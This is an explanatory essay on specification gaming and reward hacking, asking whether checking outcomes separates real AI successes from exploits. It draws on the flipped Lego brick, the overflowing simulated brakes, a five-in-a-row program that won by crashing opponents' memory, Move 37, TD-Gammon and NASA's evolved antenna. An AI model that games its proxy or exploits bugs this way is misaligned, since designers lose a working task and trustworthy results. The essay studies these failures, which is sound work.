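# Surprising AI Solutions That Really Work, and Whether Checking the Outcome Rules Out Gaming

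## Judging a solution by whether the intended outcome was reached

Many artificial intelligence systems work out for themselves how to do a task. The designer supplies a score, and an automatic process called a search tries many candidate solutions, keeps those that score best and builds the next candidates from them. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts by trial and error in a game or a simulated workshop, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. An evolutionary search instead copies the best designs in a population, with random changes, over many generations.

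Searches of either kind regularly produce solutions that nobody expected. Some work, including an antenna NASA has flown whose shape came from an evolutionary search. Others raise the score without doing the intended job. Both types of solution score well and look strange, so neither property distinguishes them.

Three terms help sort these solutions, and a classroom example illustrates them. A teacher who wants her pupils to learn long division sets a take-home worksheet and counts the right answers. The intended outcome is pupils who can do long division. The measured proxy is the number of right answers, which she scores because she cannot see the ability directly. The specification is everything she fixes to state the task, including the marking scheme, the take-home setting and whatever rules she remembered to set. For a simulated robot, the specification also includes the reward, the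 simulator and the rule for when an attempt ends.

### From a definition to a test

*Specification gaming*, a post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) for the AI company DeepMind, defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its example, too, comes from school. A student who copies someone else's homework gets the right answers without learning the material.

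The definition contains two yes-or-no conditions: whether the solution satisfied the proxy and whether it reached the intended outcome. Under the divergence test, a solution that satisfied the proxy but missed the outcome is an exploit and a case of gaming. The answers have four possible combinations, and the worksheet can illustrate them all.

| | Intended outcome reached | Intended outcome not reached |
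|---|---|---|
| **Proxy satisfied** | Genuine success: the pupil learns to divide and gets the answers right | Exploit: the pupil copies the answers from a friend |
| **Proxy not satisfied** | Missed success: the pupil learns to divide and leaves the worksheet on the bus | Plain failure: the pupil neither learns to divide nor gets the answers right |

A pupil who learned the material but left her worksheet on the bus has done nothing wrong; her mark doesn't reflect what she learned. A search makes such errors hard to notice because it discards low-scoring solutions, and nobody looks at them again. The solutions it returns have nearly always satisfied the proxy, so the only open question is whether they reached the intended outcome.

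Both questions can also have answers in degrees. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a version for training that is still under way. Write $P_t$ for the agent's score on the proxy after $t$ steps of training, and $Q_t$ for the quality of its work on the task at the same point, as someone assesses it independently. The warning sign is

$$P_{t+1} - P_t > 0 \quad \text{while} \quad Q_{t+1} - Q_t < 0,$$

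which is to say that the score goes up while the real performance goes down. The same paper warns that this sign does not catch everything. An exploit may be there from the start, or it may raise the score and leave the quality of the work where it was. (A pupil who copies from the first day of term never gets worse at division.) The divergence test covers these cases as well, because it concerns where a solution ends up and not which way it has been moving.

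The idea is still used, often under the name "reward hacking". *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, uses the term when a system improves a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts instead of improving the intended outcome.

### The flipped brick

Krakovna and colleagues explain gaming with an example from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another, with 7.5 seconds for each attempt. The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for a finished stack, because random movements almost never stack two bricks, so it had no reward to learn from.

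So the team rewarded progress along the way. The agent could earn 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick, 0.25 once the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for a completed stack. The 0.25 reward was meant for grasping the brick, and the team stated its assumption that a brick can be that high only if the arm is holding it.

The assumption failed when the team calculated the height from the wrong point on the brick. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down. The arm flipped the red brick and collected the reward without picking it up and setting it on the blue one, which would have been harder.

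The post gives the impression that the reward grew with height, and a reader asked why the arm did not put the red brick upside down on top of the blue one, where its bottom face would have been even higher. Krakovna explained in the comments under a republished copy of the DeepMind post that the agent received a fixed reward once the bottom face passed 3 cm. Flipping the brick was enough to earn this reward, and extra height would have added nothing.

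By the divergence test this is an exploit, because the agent earned the grasping reward without putting the red brick on the blue one. Anyone could see this by looking at the two bricks. Popov and colleagues encountered the flip while they were still designing the reward, along with a related failure in which the agent did not stack the bricks because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. Their final controllers stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

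### One spectrum, and no objective way to divide it

Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped brick at one end of a spectrum of unexpected solutions and Move 37, which surprised human experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol, at the other. A solution's place on the spectrum depends on how correct the specification is. An inventive search produces something new and welcome if the specification is correct, but a result like the flipped brick if it is faulty. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them."

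This is odd because the definition a few paragraphs earlier seems to draw the distinction. The explanation is probably that the definition depends on what somebody intended, which an observer cannot infer from the behaviour. The post describes two people who would judge the same trick differently. A researcher who uses Atari games to compare learning algorithms wants to know whether an algorithm can raise a given score, so finding a loophole is a sign of strength. Someone who wants Lego bricks stacked will count the loophole as a failure.

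Designers' intentions are also incomplete. According to Krakovna and colleagues, a fuller statement of the Lego task would add that the red brick's top face must be above its bottom face, and that its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue brick. Hardly anyone would think to state these conditions before seeing a robot violate them. Designers often learn how correct a specification is only after a search algorithm has optimized for it.

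The divergence test is still useful despite this limit. It requires someone to state the outcome they wanted, but once they have, it correctly distinguishes a real solution from gaming. AlphaGo's designers wanted a program that wins at Go, and it won. Popov and colleagues wanted a stack of blocks and did not get one. Both solutions were odd, so the oddness of the method rightly plays no part in either verdict.

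The divergence test is also practical. Krakovna and colleagues observe that people often find it easier to evaluate whether a system has achieved an outcome than to specify that outcome explicitly. For example, it is easier to see whether two Lego bricks are stacked than to write a rule for "stacked" that has no loopholes. The test only requires people to evaluate the outcome, which makes it the natural candidate for telling real successes from exploits. Evaluation may not be as easy, however, when the outcome is less visible.

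### Legitimate surprises

Researchers in evolutionary computation had been swapping such stories for decades, mostly by word of mouth. In 2020, Lehman, Clune and colleagues published the best of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32, sorted into four categories.

"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" calls one category "misspecified fitness functions". A fitness function is the score that an evolutionary search uses to choose which candidates to keep. In 1994 Karl Sims scored virtual creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or snakelike motions. He got tall, rigid bodies that fell over, which gave them a high average speed because the trial was short. A second category, "unintended debugging", covers searches that exploit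 faults in software or hardware. Robert Feldt was evolving a system to brake aircraft on a carrier deck when he received nearly perfect solutions suspiciously early. The search had found braking forces so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero. Both cases count as exploits under the divergence test.

A third category, "convergence with biology", covers results that resemble something in nature, such as soft robots that crawl like inchworms using opposed muscle groups. This resemblance doesn't show whether a solution involved gaming, so the category isn't relevant here.

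In the remaining category, evolution exceeds the experimenter's expectations. Lehman and colleagues reserve it for "legitimate solutions", which go beyond what the experimenters expected without subverting their intent or exploiting a latent bug. Surprise alone does not qualify or disqualify a solution. Lehman and colleagues treat surprise as a fact about the experimenter, who got a result significantly different from what he or she expected.

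One of their cases is an example of the divergence test, though they don't call it that. Babak Hodjat was testing a computing platform on the multiplexer problem, in which a program must learn to forward the right input signal. The search returned programs that seemed to have too few rules to do this. The experimenters suspected an exploit, so they ran one of the programs on every possible case, expecting to expose a bug in the fitness calculation. It got every case right, which showed that it was a valid solution. The search had used the order in which the platform evaluated the program's rules as part of the computation.

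The standard for legitimacy is nevertheless a little stricter than the divergence test, because it rules out exploiting a bug as well as subverting the experimenter's intent. Subverting the intent roughly means missing the intended outcome, which the test would detect. But a solution could in principle exploit a bug and still deliver what the experimenter wanted, in which case it would pass the test without counting as legitimate.

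A robot gait that the same people have listed in two different places shows how much this matters. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to have many ways to walk, so that it could keep going after damage. Their search looked for the fastest gait for every combination of how long each foot touched the ground. The team assumed that no gait could exist for the combination in which no foot touched the ground, but the search found one in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues list this among the unexpected yet valid solutions.

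*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a sequel published six years later, with Lehman, Clune and Krakovna among its authors. One of its 26 anecdotes is about a simulated humanoid. The usual version of the task ends an attempt as soon as the robot's torso drops below a set height. Sumeet Batra and colleagues, who were also collecting varied gaits, removed that rule. The humanoid fell over and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost never touching the ground. The height rule had kept this working gait from being found. Yet *AI Finds A Way* calls the hip-gliding an exploit and describes the six-legged robot's upside-down walk as a similar one.

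The 2020 and 2026 accounts of the elbow-walking robot agree on the facts but use different definitions. Dharna and colleagues count any "effective but unintended way to obtain reward" as reward hacking, which includes walking on elbows or hips because nobody intended a robot to do either. Under the divergence test, neither gait is reward hacking if we take the experimenters at their word, because both teams wanted gaits that covered the whole range of foot contact, including the end they thought impossible, and both got them. The disagreement is over whether a designer's intention covers only the result or also how the robot achieves it.

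For scientific work, where a surprising route is often the whole attraction, Dharna and colleagues rely on strong checks, such as automated verifiers, physical constraints and experiments, to separate discoveries from artifacts. These checks are forms of verification, which uses something other than the original score to find out whether a solution reached the intended outcome. Under the divergence test, read literally, a solution that reached that outcome cannot be an exploit. Is confirming the outcome therefore enough to rule out gaming?

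## Unexpected game moves and what surprise is evidence of

Board games are a good place to begin because anyone can check who won. They also provide the best-known cases of a machine doing something experts did not expect. People tend to take unexpected moves as a sign of brilliance or cheating, so it helps to know first what surprise is.

### Surprise depends on who is watching

Lehman and colleagues use "surprise" to mean a gap between a result and someone's expectations, which may come from intuition, past experience or a theoretical model. The same result can surprise two people to different degrees without either being mistaken. How surprising a solution is doesn't establish whether it reaches the goal.

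A program can surprise the person who wrote it, even though every instruction is there to read. Lehman and colleagues explain this with a well-known result in theoretical computer science that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. They also warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. For example, falling over sounds like an obvious way for a simulated creature to score well on speed once you have heard of one doing it.

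A lack of surprise does not show that a solution is valid, at least when the people looking at it know little about the subject. In one of their anecdotes, Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary search to work out how rock was arranged underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. The fitness function was a standard criterion in geology, and the search returned layouts with very high scores, which delighted the experimenters. Then an expert looked at the layouts, which were chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks, and declared that nobody with the smallest experience of seismic data could accept them as a solution.

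### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. Under the conditions that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2016), set out in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, each player had two hours, followed by three countdown periods of 60 seconds, and the player who moved second received 7.5 points in compensation. The half point rules out a draw. Lee recalled in Google's *8 years later* that he had expected an easy victory, but he lost the first game on 9 March.

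DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes a system with two neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on numbers adjusted in training. The policy network selects promising moves, and the value network predicts who will win from a given position. DeepMind trained the system first on thousands of games between experts, then on thousands more that it played against versions of itself. During a game, AlphaGo combined the two networks with a search through possible continuations.

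AlphaGo played black in the second game, on 10 March. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), posted the next day on the computer science blog Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP, describes the position. Lee had just placed a white stone at Q11, on the fourth line from the right-hand edge, to stake out territory on that side. The commentator Michael Redmond, an American professional, thought the more normal reply was P7, which would have supported the black stones at the lower right. AlphaGo played P10. This put its stone diagonally next to Lee's and one line closer to the centre, a move Go players call a shoulder hit.

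The usual objection to such a move is that it gives the opponent the edge of the board. Territory is easiest to surround in the corners and along the sides, and P10 seemed to invite Lee to play Q10 and secure the whole right side. In exchange, the black stone had influence towards the centre and the top of the board, which is harder to count than territory. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* describes a first impression of P10 as a beginner's move.

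Redmond thought somebody had transmitted the move wrongly. Quartz's *It's not a human move* reported that others suspected a glitch. Lee, who had left his chair while his clock was running, spent more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes before replying. He felt he had to defend the top with P11, so he did not take the right side after all. Near the end of the game, AlphaGo's stones forced him back two rows from the boundary he could have had on the right.

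Google put the chance of a human playing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. According to Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, the figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations. This makes Move 37 a rare case in which somebody has measured a surprise. Information theory gives an event of probability $p$ a surprisal of $-\log_2 p$ bits, so

$$-\log_2 (0.0001) \approx 13.3,$$

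which is slightly more surprising than a fair coin landing heads thirteen times in a row.

The number is impressive, but it doesn't measure how good the move was. There were at most 36 stones on the board, which left at least 325 empty points. An expert would seriously consider only a small fraction of these. Many of the others were probably about as unlikely as P10, and most of them would have been terrible moves. Hassabis says in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that anyone can be original on a Go board by playing at random, but a move is creative only if it is also effective.

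Two later moves in the match support his view. In the fourth game Lee played move 78, and Google also puts the chance of that move at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo replied with a mistake, and Lee won. In the fifth game AlphaGo's move 48 looked to Redmond like an error similar to the one in the game before. Hassabis wrote that an odd early move in this game might instead have been "a creative and effective new move". AlphaGo won anyway, after 280 moves, and took the match four games to one.

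### Did Move 37 win the game?

Lee lost the second game at move 211. He told the press afterwards that he was speechless, that it had been "a very clear loss", and that he had never felt he was leading, according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016).

AlphaGo's win does not prove that Move 37 was right, because a player can win after a bad move if the opponent makes a worse one. DeepMind calls the move pivotal, and Hassabis calls it critical. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* disagrees, citing an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards. Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean professional who commentated on the game, blamed the loss on mistakes that Lee made once he was down to his countdown periods. However, Hassabis said that AlphaGo had been confident of winning from about halfway, when the professionals still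 could not tell who was ahead.

There is also some evidence about the move itself. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, wrote on the day of the game that the shoulder hit made sense of two earlier moves, 15 and 29, and that AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory there. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* asked who, apart from AlphaGo, could check the human commentators. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) later ran the game through KataGo, a strong Go program developed outside DeepMind. KataGo would have made one other exchange of stones first and then played the same move. Like AlphaGo, KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it may share some of AlphaGo's blind spots, but its analysis checks the move itself, which the result of the game could not do.

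The move may have worked partly because it rattled Lee. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* describes it as a blow to him "in human terms" and compares him to Garry Kasparov, who played well below his usual standard against the chess computer Deep Blue. Lee spent a good deal of time on his reply and seemed to stumble later for lack of it. But this is unlikely to be why AlphaGo chose the move. AlphaGo had practised against versions of itself, which could not be intimidated, so its training had no obvious way to reward intimidation. KataGo also prefers the move, and its evaluation does not depend on Lee's state of mind.

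### Why games are the easy case

The divergence test is easy to apply to AlphaGo because the measured proxy and the intended outcome are both winning under the rules. A Go board in a computer's memory leaves out nothing that matters to the game, whereas a simulated robot's floor may differ from a real one. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives much the same reason for the long popularity of board games in AI research. Their performance measures are clear-cut, and a program can easily simulate the board, the legal moves and the rule that decides who has won.

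This helps explain why good moves can look bad. Commentators on the match found it strange that AlphaGo sometimes gave up points for nothing. Irpan (2016) explained that a program of this kind maximises its chance of victory and ignores the margin. Write $a$ for a possible move and $m$ for the final margin in points. AlphaGo looks for the move with the highest

$$P(m > 0 \mid a),$$

whereas someone who judges a position by counting territory will tend to favour the move with the highest expected margin, $E[m \mid a]$.

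Win probability and expected margin can favor different moves. Suppose one move wins by half a point 95% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point, while another wins by 20.5 points 80% of the time and otherwise loses by 5.5. The expected margins are 0.45 points and 15.3 points, so the second move looks far better to anyone counting points. But the first move is better because it wins more often, and the size of a win doesn't matter in Go.

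In such a position, the human experts, not the program, are relying on a proxy. Territory is usually a good guide to who will win, but when the move that gains the most territory isn't the move most likely to win, a program that pursues the win directly will seem to blunder. The surprise reveals a gap between the experts' rule of thumb and the goal, not a fault in the program's score.

### TD-Gammon and the opening that experts gave up

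Something similar had already happened in backgammon, where the evidence for individual moves is better. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, developed in the early 1990s, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network estimated the outcome of the game from each position. After every move, training shifted the earlier estimates towards the newest one, and at the end of the game it shifted them towards the actual result. Tesauro gave the stronger versions some hand-designed descriptions of the board, but no expert told the program which moves were good. Version 2.1 played 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, and lost by a single point overall.

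Backgammon players move their checkers around a track of 24 points according to the dice. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the start. For about 30 years, nearly all experts played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by using the 1 to move a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point. This move, called slotting, leaves the checker exposed, but if the opponent misses it, the player can quickly build a strong blocking position. TD-Gammon preferred to split the two rearmost checkers by moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point.

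To find out which play was better, analysts used a rollout. A computer sets up the position after each candidate play and finishes the game several thousand times, with different dice each time. The play with the better average result is judged the better one. If $x_i$ is the number of points won or lost in game $i$, the estimated value of a play over $N$ games is

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i .$$

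Luck matters less as the number of games grows. Ignoring doubled stakes and the very rare triple win, each result lies between −2 and 2 points, so the standard error of the average is at most $2/\sqrt{N}$. With 5,000 games for each of two plays, the standard error of the difference between their averages is at most 0.04 points.

In a TD-Gammon rollout published with a 1992 article by Robertie, slotting came out worse than splitting. A few top players began to try splitting and had some notable tournament successes. By 1995, Tesauro reported, splitting had almost entirely replaced slotting in tournament play.

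Tesauro's second example is more striking because nobody questioned the human play at the time. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4. He hit an enemy checker with two of his own and used the rest of the roll to move two more from the 11 point to the 7 point. Three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon also chose the hit, but would have used the rest of the roll to advance two checkers from the 21 point to the 17 point. This went against the traditional view that the 21 point was the better defensive position and the 7 point the better block. In the rollout, TD-Gammon's play scored better by nearly a tenth of a point, and experts revised their opinion of the 17 point.

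An obvious objection to this evidence is that TD-Gammon performed the rollouts itself. If it misplayed certain positions, the same errors would appear in the thousands of games meant to test its choice.

The objection has some force, but less than it seems. A rollout counts the results of finished games, which are decided by the rules, so it does not rest on the network's evaluation of the original position. Imperfect play afterwards affects both candidate moves, and much of the resulting error may cancel when they are compared. Tesauro also reports that rollouts by Expert Backgammon, a commercial program that did not play at expert level, gave reliable answers about most normal positions. They were less reliable for decisions about doubling the stakes. For the opening, the tournament results of people who had adopted the split provided a further check that did not depend on TD-Gammon's skill.

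A win against an outside opponent helps rule out a weakness of self-play. Tesauro warns that in games without dice, a program that trains against itself may see only a narrow range of positions, and could settle on a horrible strategy that works well against a copy with the same habits. Researchers had found such problems in checkers and Go. In backgammon, the dice expose the learner to varied positions, which may be why even crude methods do well. Pollack and Blair, in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, obtained a competitive player by simple hill-climbing, starting with a network whose weights were all zero. Games against Robertie and Lee were valuable evidence because neither man had learned the program's habits. Still, beating one champion does not guarantee beating everybody, and researchers later defeated very strong Go programs with some very odd opponents.

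### What became of the human game

Much of what was surprising in both episodes has since become ordinary, and in Go the change came quickly. During the match, Song Taegon, a Korean professional, said that people had begun to rethink moves they had regarded as bad. A year later DeepMind (2017) published reactions from leading players. Zhou Ruiyang, a former world champion, said that AlphaGo had affected more or less everyone and that "no move is impossible to play anymore". These reactions come from admirers on a company's website and don't measure how anyone's play changed. But Redmond's prediction that AlphaGo's play would be a huge study tool for professionals has held up well, if one counts its successors. Players now routinely review their games with programs such as KataGo.

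Surprise wears off in this way because people revise their expectations. Splitting with an opening 2-1 surprised experts in 1991 but would have surprised nobody in 1995, although the play was equally good in both years. Tesauro notes that backgammon and Othello experts had already abandoned many beliefs they once held almost unanimously.

Ten years after the match, Hassabis (2026) wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that Move 37 had signalled that the techniques for tackling real scientific problems were now available. Later successes give this claim some support. But in the game that produced Move 37, the score and the goal were the same thing, which is seldom true of scientific problems and may not always be true even in board games.

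### Winning by exhausting the opponent's memory

In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI course at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs for a five-in-a-row tournament as their final project. The game, a relative of noughts and crosses, was played on an infinitely large board. Most programs searched through possible moves. One instead used a neural network, produced by an evolutionary search, that could output a very wide range of coordinates. Lehman and colleagues report that the evolutionary search arrived at a strategy that won many games, which was to immediately place a piece extremely far away.

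This move was worthless in five-in-a-row, because a piece that far away doesn't help complete a row. It was still legal, since the board had no edge. The opposing programs enlarged their stored picture of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the game.

AlphaGo and this program both won under the rules of their competitions. The difference is in what people wanted a win to show. The distant move was a success if the aim was to place first in the tournament, and rivals were responsible for programs that crashed on a legal move. It was an exploit if the aim was to write a program that plays five-in-a-row well, which is presumably the aim of a class project. Lehman and colleagues group the story with searches that exploit bugs, although here the bug was in the opponents' software.

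Checking the move against a differently programmed opponent easily separates the two aims. One that stored only the pieces played, and not every empty square between them, would have survived the distant move and gained a free turn. A move that works only against opponents with a particular programming fault shows little about skill at the game. The KataGo analysis is a similar check on Move 37, and it supports the move without relying on any weakness of Lee's.

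Even in games, therefore, checking the outcome does not completely rule out gaming. Winning is very nearly the goal, but players also assume that the opponent will be working properly.

### How strong a warning is surprise?

Most exploits surprise the people who find them, for the simple reason that designers close the loopholes they foresee. Lehman and colleagues say of exploited bugs that they surprise "almost by definition". This suggests using surprise as an alarm, and Bayes' rule shows how good an alarm it is. Let $E$ mean that a high-scoring solution is an exploit, $G$ that it is a genuine success, and $S$ that it surprises its designers. Then

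$$\frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(G \mid S)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(G)} \times \frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(S \mid G)}.$$

If nearly all exploits are surprising, $P(S \mid E)$ is close to 1, and the strength of the alarm depends on how often genuine successes are surprising too. Imagine that one high-scoring solution in ten is an exploit. If only a tenth of the genuine successes surprise anyone, a surprising solution has about a 53% chance of being an exploit. If nine tenths of them do, the chance is about 11%, hardly more than before anybody was surprised. (The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.)

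Surprise is most useful as a warning where designers have a good idea of what success looks like. It is weak evidence about a program that evaluates moves better than they do. By the mid-1990s, experts had come to assume that an odd play by TD-Gammon was probably right. Surprise will also become a weaker warning in other fields as programs overtake the people who judge them.

Three cases from the previous section show the alarm at work. In each, the designers had firm expectations and the search violated them.

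Antoine Cully's team had the firmest expectation of all, since they thought their six-legged robot could not walk with its feet off the ground. When the search reported such a gait, they had to watch a video to learn that the robot had flipped over and was using its elbows. The scoring ignored the first few tenths of a second of the simulation, so the robot's feet could touch the ground before it flipped. The team had added this rule to measure the steady gait and leave out the starting position, and the steady gait did keep the feet in the air, so the robot was not exploiting a loophole.

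So the team was surprised because it wrongly believed that robots need feet to walk. Whether the gait was an exploit depends on what the designers intended, not on the team's surprise. The video also doesn't show that a real robot could walk this way. Cully's method tests that later, when a damaged robot tries gaits from the collection and keeps one that works.

Babak Hodjat's multiplexer programs raised a more specific suspicion, because they seemed to have too few rules for the task. A multiplexer has data inputs and address inputs, and it must pass on the data input that the address selects. With two address inputs and four data inputs, there are $2^6 = 64$ possible cases. With three and eight, there are $2^{11} = 2{,}048$. The experimenters could therefore settle the matter by running a program on every case, and the program passed.

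This left them more confused than before, because they now knew that the program worked but had not yet discovered that it used the rule order. They could have accepted it without that explanation, because a complete run of the cases had already shown that it did its job on that platform.

Robert Feldt's aircraft brakes also seemed too good, and they had arrived too soon, since he had expected the search to need many generations. He could find no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator and found that very large forces overflowed and were recorded as zero. A force of zero puts no strain on the aircraft, the pilot or the cable that stops them, so brakes that would really have applied an enormous force earned a perfect score.

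A search that finds bugs by accident can also be used to find them deliberately. Feldt's later work on this idea helped start a field called search-based software engineering.

Hodjat's team and Feldt both first thought that a result so good must be false. Feldt was right, because the brakes were lethal, but the program Hodjat's team doubted did work. Their surprise was an excellent reason to check, but they could not have judged from the strength of their surprise which result was real.

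## NASA's evolved antenna and measurement on the built object

The antenna on NASA's 2006 Space Technology 5 mission looks like a bent paper clip. Like Robert Feldt's aircraft brakes, it came from an evolutionary search that depended on a simulator, but engineers built and measured this antenna before using it in space.

The mission's three satellites, each about 53 cm across and 48 cm high, studied how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetic surroundings. Each had one antenna on its top and another on its underside. NASA hired the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University to design the antennas by conventional methods. A group based at NASA's Ames Research Center worked independently on an evolved alternative.

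### What the antenna had to do

The main requirements appear in a paper by Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Gain between 40° and 80° from the antenna's axis, all the way round | At least 0 dBic |
| Standing-wave ratio when transmitting, at 8470 MHz | Under 1.2 |
| Standing-wave ratio when receiving, at 7209.125 MHz | Under 1.5 |
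| Size | Fits in a cylinder 15.24 cm high and 15.24 cm wide |
| Mass | Under 165 g |

Gain is the power an antenna sends in one direction divided by the power it would send there if it spread the same total evenly in all directions. In decibels, a power ratio of $r$ is $10\log_{10} r$. In dBic, the "i" stands for isotropic, meaning the evenly spreading reference, and the "c" for circular polarisation, in which the wave's electric field rotates as it travels. A gain of 0 dBic equals the reference, 3 dBic is about twice as strong, and −5 dBic is about a third as strong. An antenna cannot create power, so more gain in one direction means less in another.

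The standing-wave ratio describes how well the antenna accepts a signal from its cable. Part of the signal bounces back where the two meet and interferes with the part still arriving, which makes the voltage higher at some points along the cable than at others. The ratio $S$ is the highest voltage divided by the lowest. It equals 1 when nothing bounces back, and the share of power reflected is

$$\left(\frac{S-1}{S+1}\right)^2 .$$

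The limit of 1.2 therefore allows about 0.8% of the power to be lost, and the limit of 1.5 allows 4%. The hard part was getting a wide beam and good matching at two well-separated frequencies from an antenna small enough to fit in a fruit bowl.

### Wire shapes as building instructions

In the Ames group's main search, each candidate was a small program that built an antenna. The programs were in the style of Logo, a language children use to steer a turtle around a screen. The command "forward" added a straight wire of a given length and radius and moved to its far end. Three "rotate" commands changed the direction of the next wire. Construction started from a feed wire 0.4 cm long, and a branch in the program produced a branch in the antenna. For the first design, the program described a single arm, and the computer added three copies of it, turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

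A random change to such a program produces a new shape, which the simulator can score like any other. The best program had sequences of up to a dozen rotations, although two are enough to point a wire in any direction.

The simulator, called the Numerical Electromagnetics Code, calculated each candidate's gain and standing-wave ratios. The fitness function then multiplied three terms, and the search tried to make the product as small as possible:

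$$F = V \times G \times O .$$

$V$ rises with the standing-wave ratios at the two frequencies, steeply once they approach the limits. $G$ starts at 1 and grows with every shortfall in gain. The program checked the gain at intervals of 5 degrees. $O$ also starts at 1 and grows by 0.1 for each direction where the gain is below the required minimum. Each term has a fixed floor. For example, a standing-wave ratio better than 1.1 counts as 1.1, so the best possible score is $1.1 \times 1.1 \times 1 \times 1 = 1.21$. Without these floors, a candidate could have made up for poor gain by continuing to improve its standing-wave ratio.

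The group set the target for gain at 0.5 dBic instead of 0 to leave room for errors in the simulation. It also scored every candidate several times, with small random changes to the joint angles and wire thicknesses to imitate manufacturing errors, and kept the worst score. This favoured shapes that would still work if built slightly inaccurately. The resulting antennas also tended to work over a broader range of frequencies.

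A satellite 13 to 15 wavelengths wide takes a long time to simulate, so during the search the program simplified the surface under the antenna to an infinite sheet of metal. The group later re-analysed its designs on a sheet with the shape and size of the satellite's top.

### From a simulated score to a real antenna

The proxy was $F$, which depends only on calculated values of gain and standing-wave ratio. The intended outcome was a working radio link between a small spinning satellite and a dish on the ground. Prototypes, tests in a special chamber, measurements on a mock-up of the satellite, and the flight connected $F$ to that outcome.

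The chamber, at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, was anechoic, meaning its walls absorbed radio waves so that the instruments picked up only what came straight from the antenna. The first design tested there, ST5-3-10, had the required gain. Lohn and colleagues describe it as 100% compliant, although its measured standing-wave ratios were slightly above the limits. They blamed a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that proper matching would bring the values within the limits. The explanation is plausible, but for this requirement they relied on a prediction over a measurement.

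A second search used a different fitness function, which aimed for a gain of 3 dBic and left out the standing-wave ratio. It also described each arm by coordinates and did not allow branches. The group built the best antenna from this search too, and according to *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden, 2008), the two antennas performed very similarly. A quirk of one fitness function is therefore unlikely to explain the success of both, though both searches used the same simulator.

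### A good antenna for the wrong orbit

NASA changed the satellites' launch vehicle while ST5-3-10 was in flight-qualification tests. The change lowered the highest point of their orbit from about 35,000 km to about 4,500 km, so the satellites would need to reach ground stations in directions that had not mattered before. Linden, Hornby and colleagues report that the antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic from 0 to 40 degrees from the axis.

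This is a modest requirement, but no antenna with four identical arms can meet it. The waves from each pair of opposite arms cancel along the axis, which leaves a null, a direction in which the antenna sends almost nothing. The chamber measurements had already shown the gain falling steeply within 20 degrees of the axis, and the 2003 paper rightly called this acceptable because nobody needed coverage in those directions.

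The antenna and its measurements had not changed. It had achieved the outcome NASA originally wanted but could not achieve the new one, and neither result involved gaming. Verification tests for a particular outcome, and a chamber test cannot predict that NASA will need a different one.

The group restarted the search with a single arm and ruled out branches, which had been hard to make precisely. Since each satellite would spin about 40 times a minute, uneven gain around the axis would have made the signal strength rise and fall with every turn. The group therefore replaced $O$ with a term based on the standard deviation of the gain around each circle of directions, so that smoother patterns scored better.

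The gain term changed too. Write $g$ for the gain in some direction, $T$ for the target and $L$ for a lower "outlier" level. The penalty became

$$p(g) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } g \ge T \\ T - g & \text{if } L \le g < T \\ (T - L) + 3(L - g) & \text{if } g < L . \end{cases}$$

At angles of 0 to 80 degrees from the axis, the target was 2.0 dBic and the outlier level was 0.0 dBic. A gain of 1.0 is between the two, so its penalty is $2.0 - 1.0 = 1.0$. A gain of −1.0 is below the outlier level, so its penalty is $(2.0 - 0.0) + 3 \times (0.0 + 1.0) = 5.0$. The second gain is only 2 decibels lower, but its penalty is five times as large because each decibel below the outlier level counts three times.

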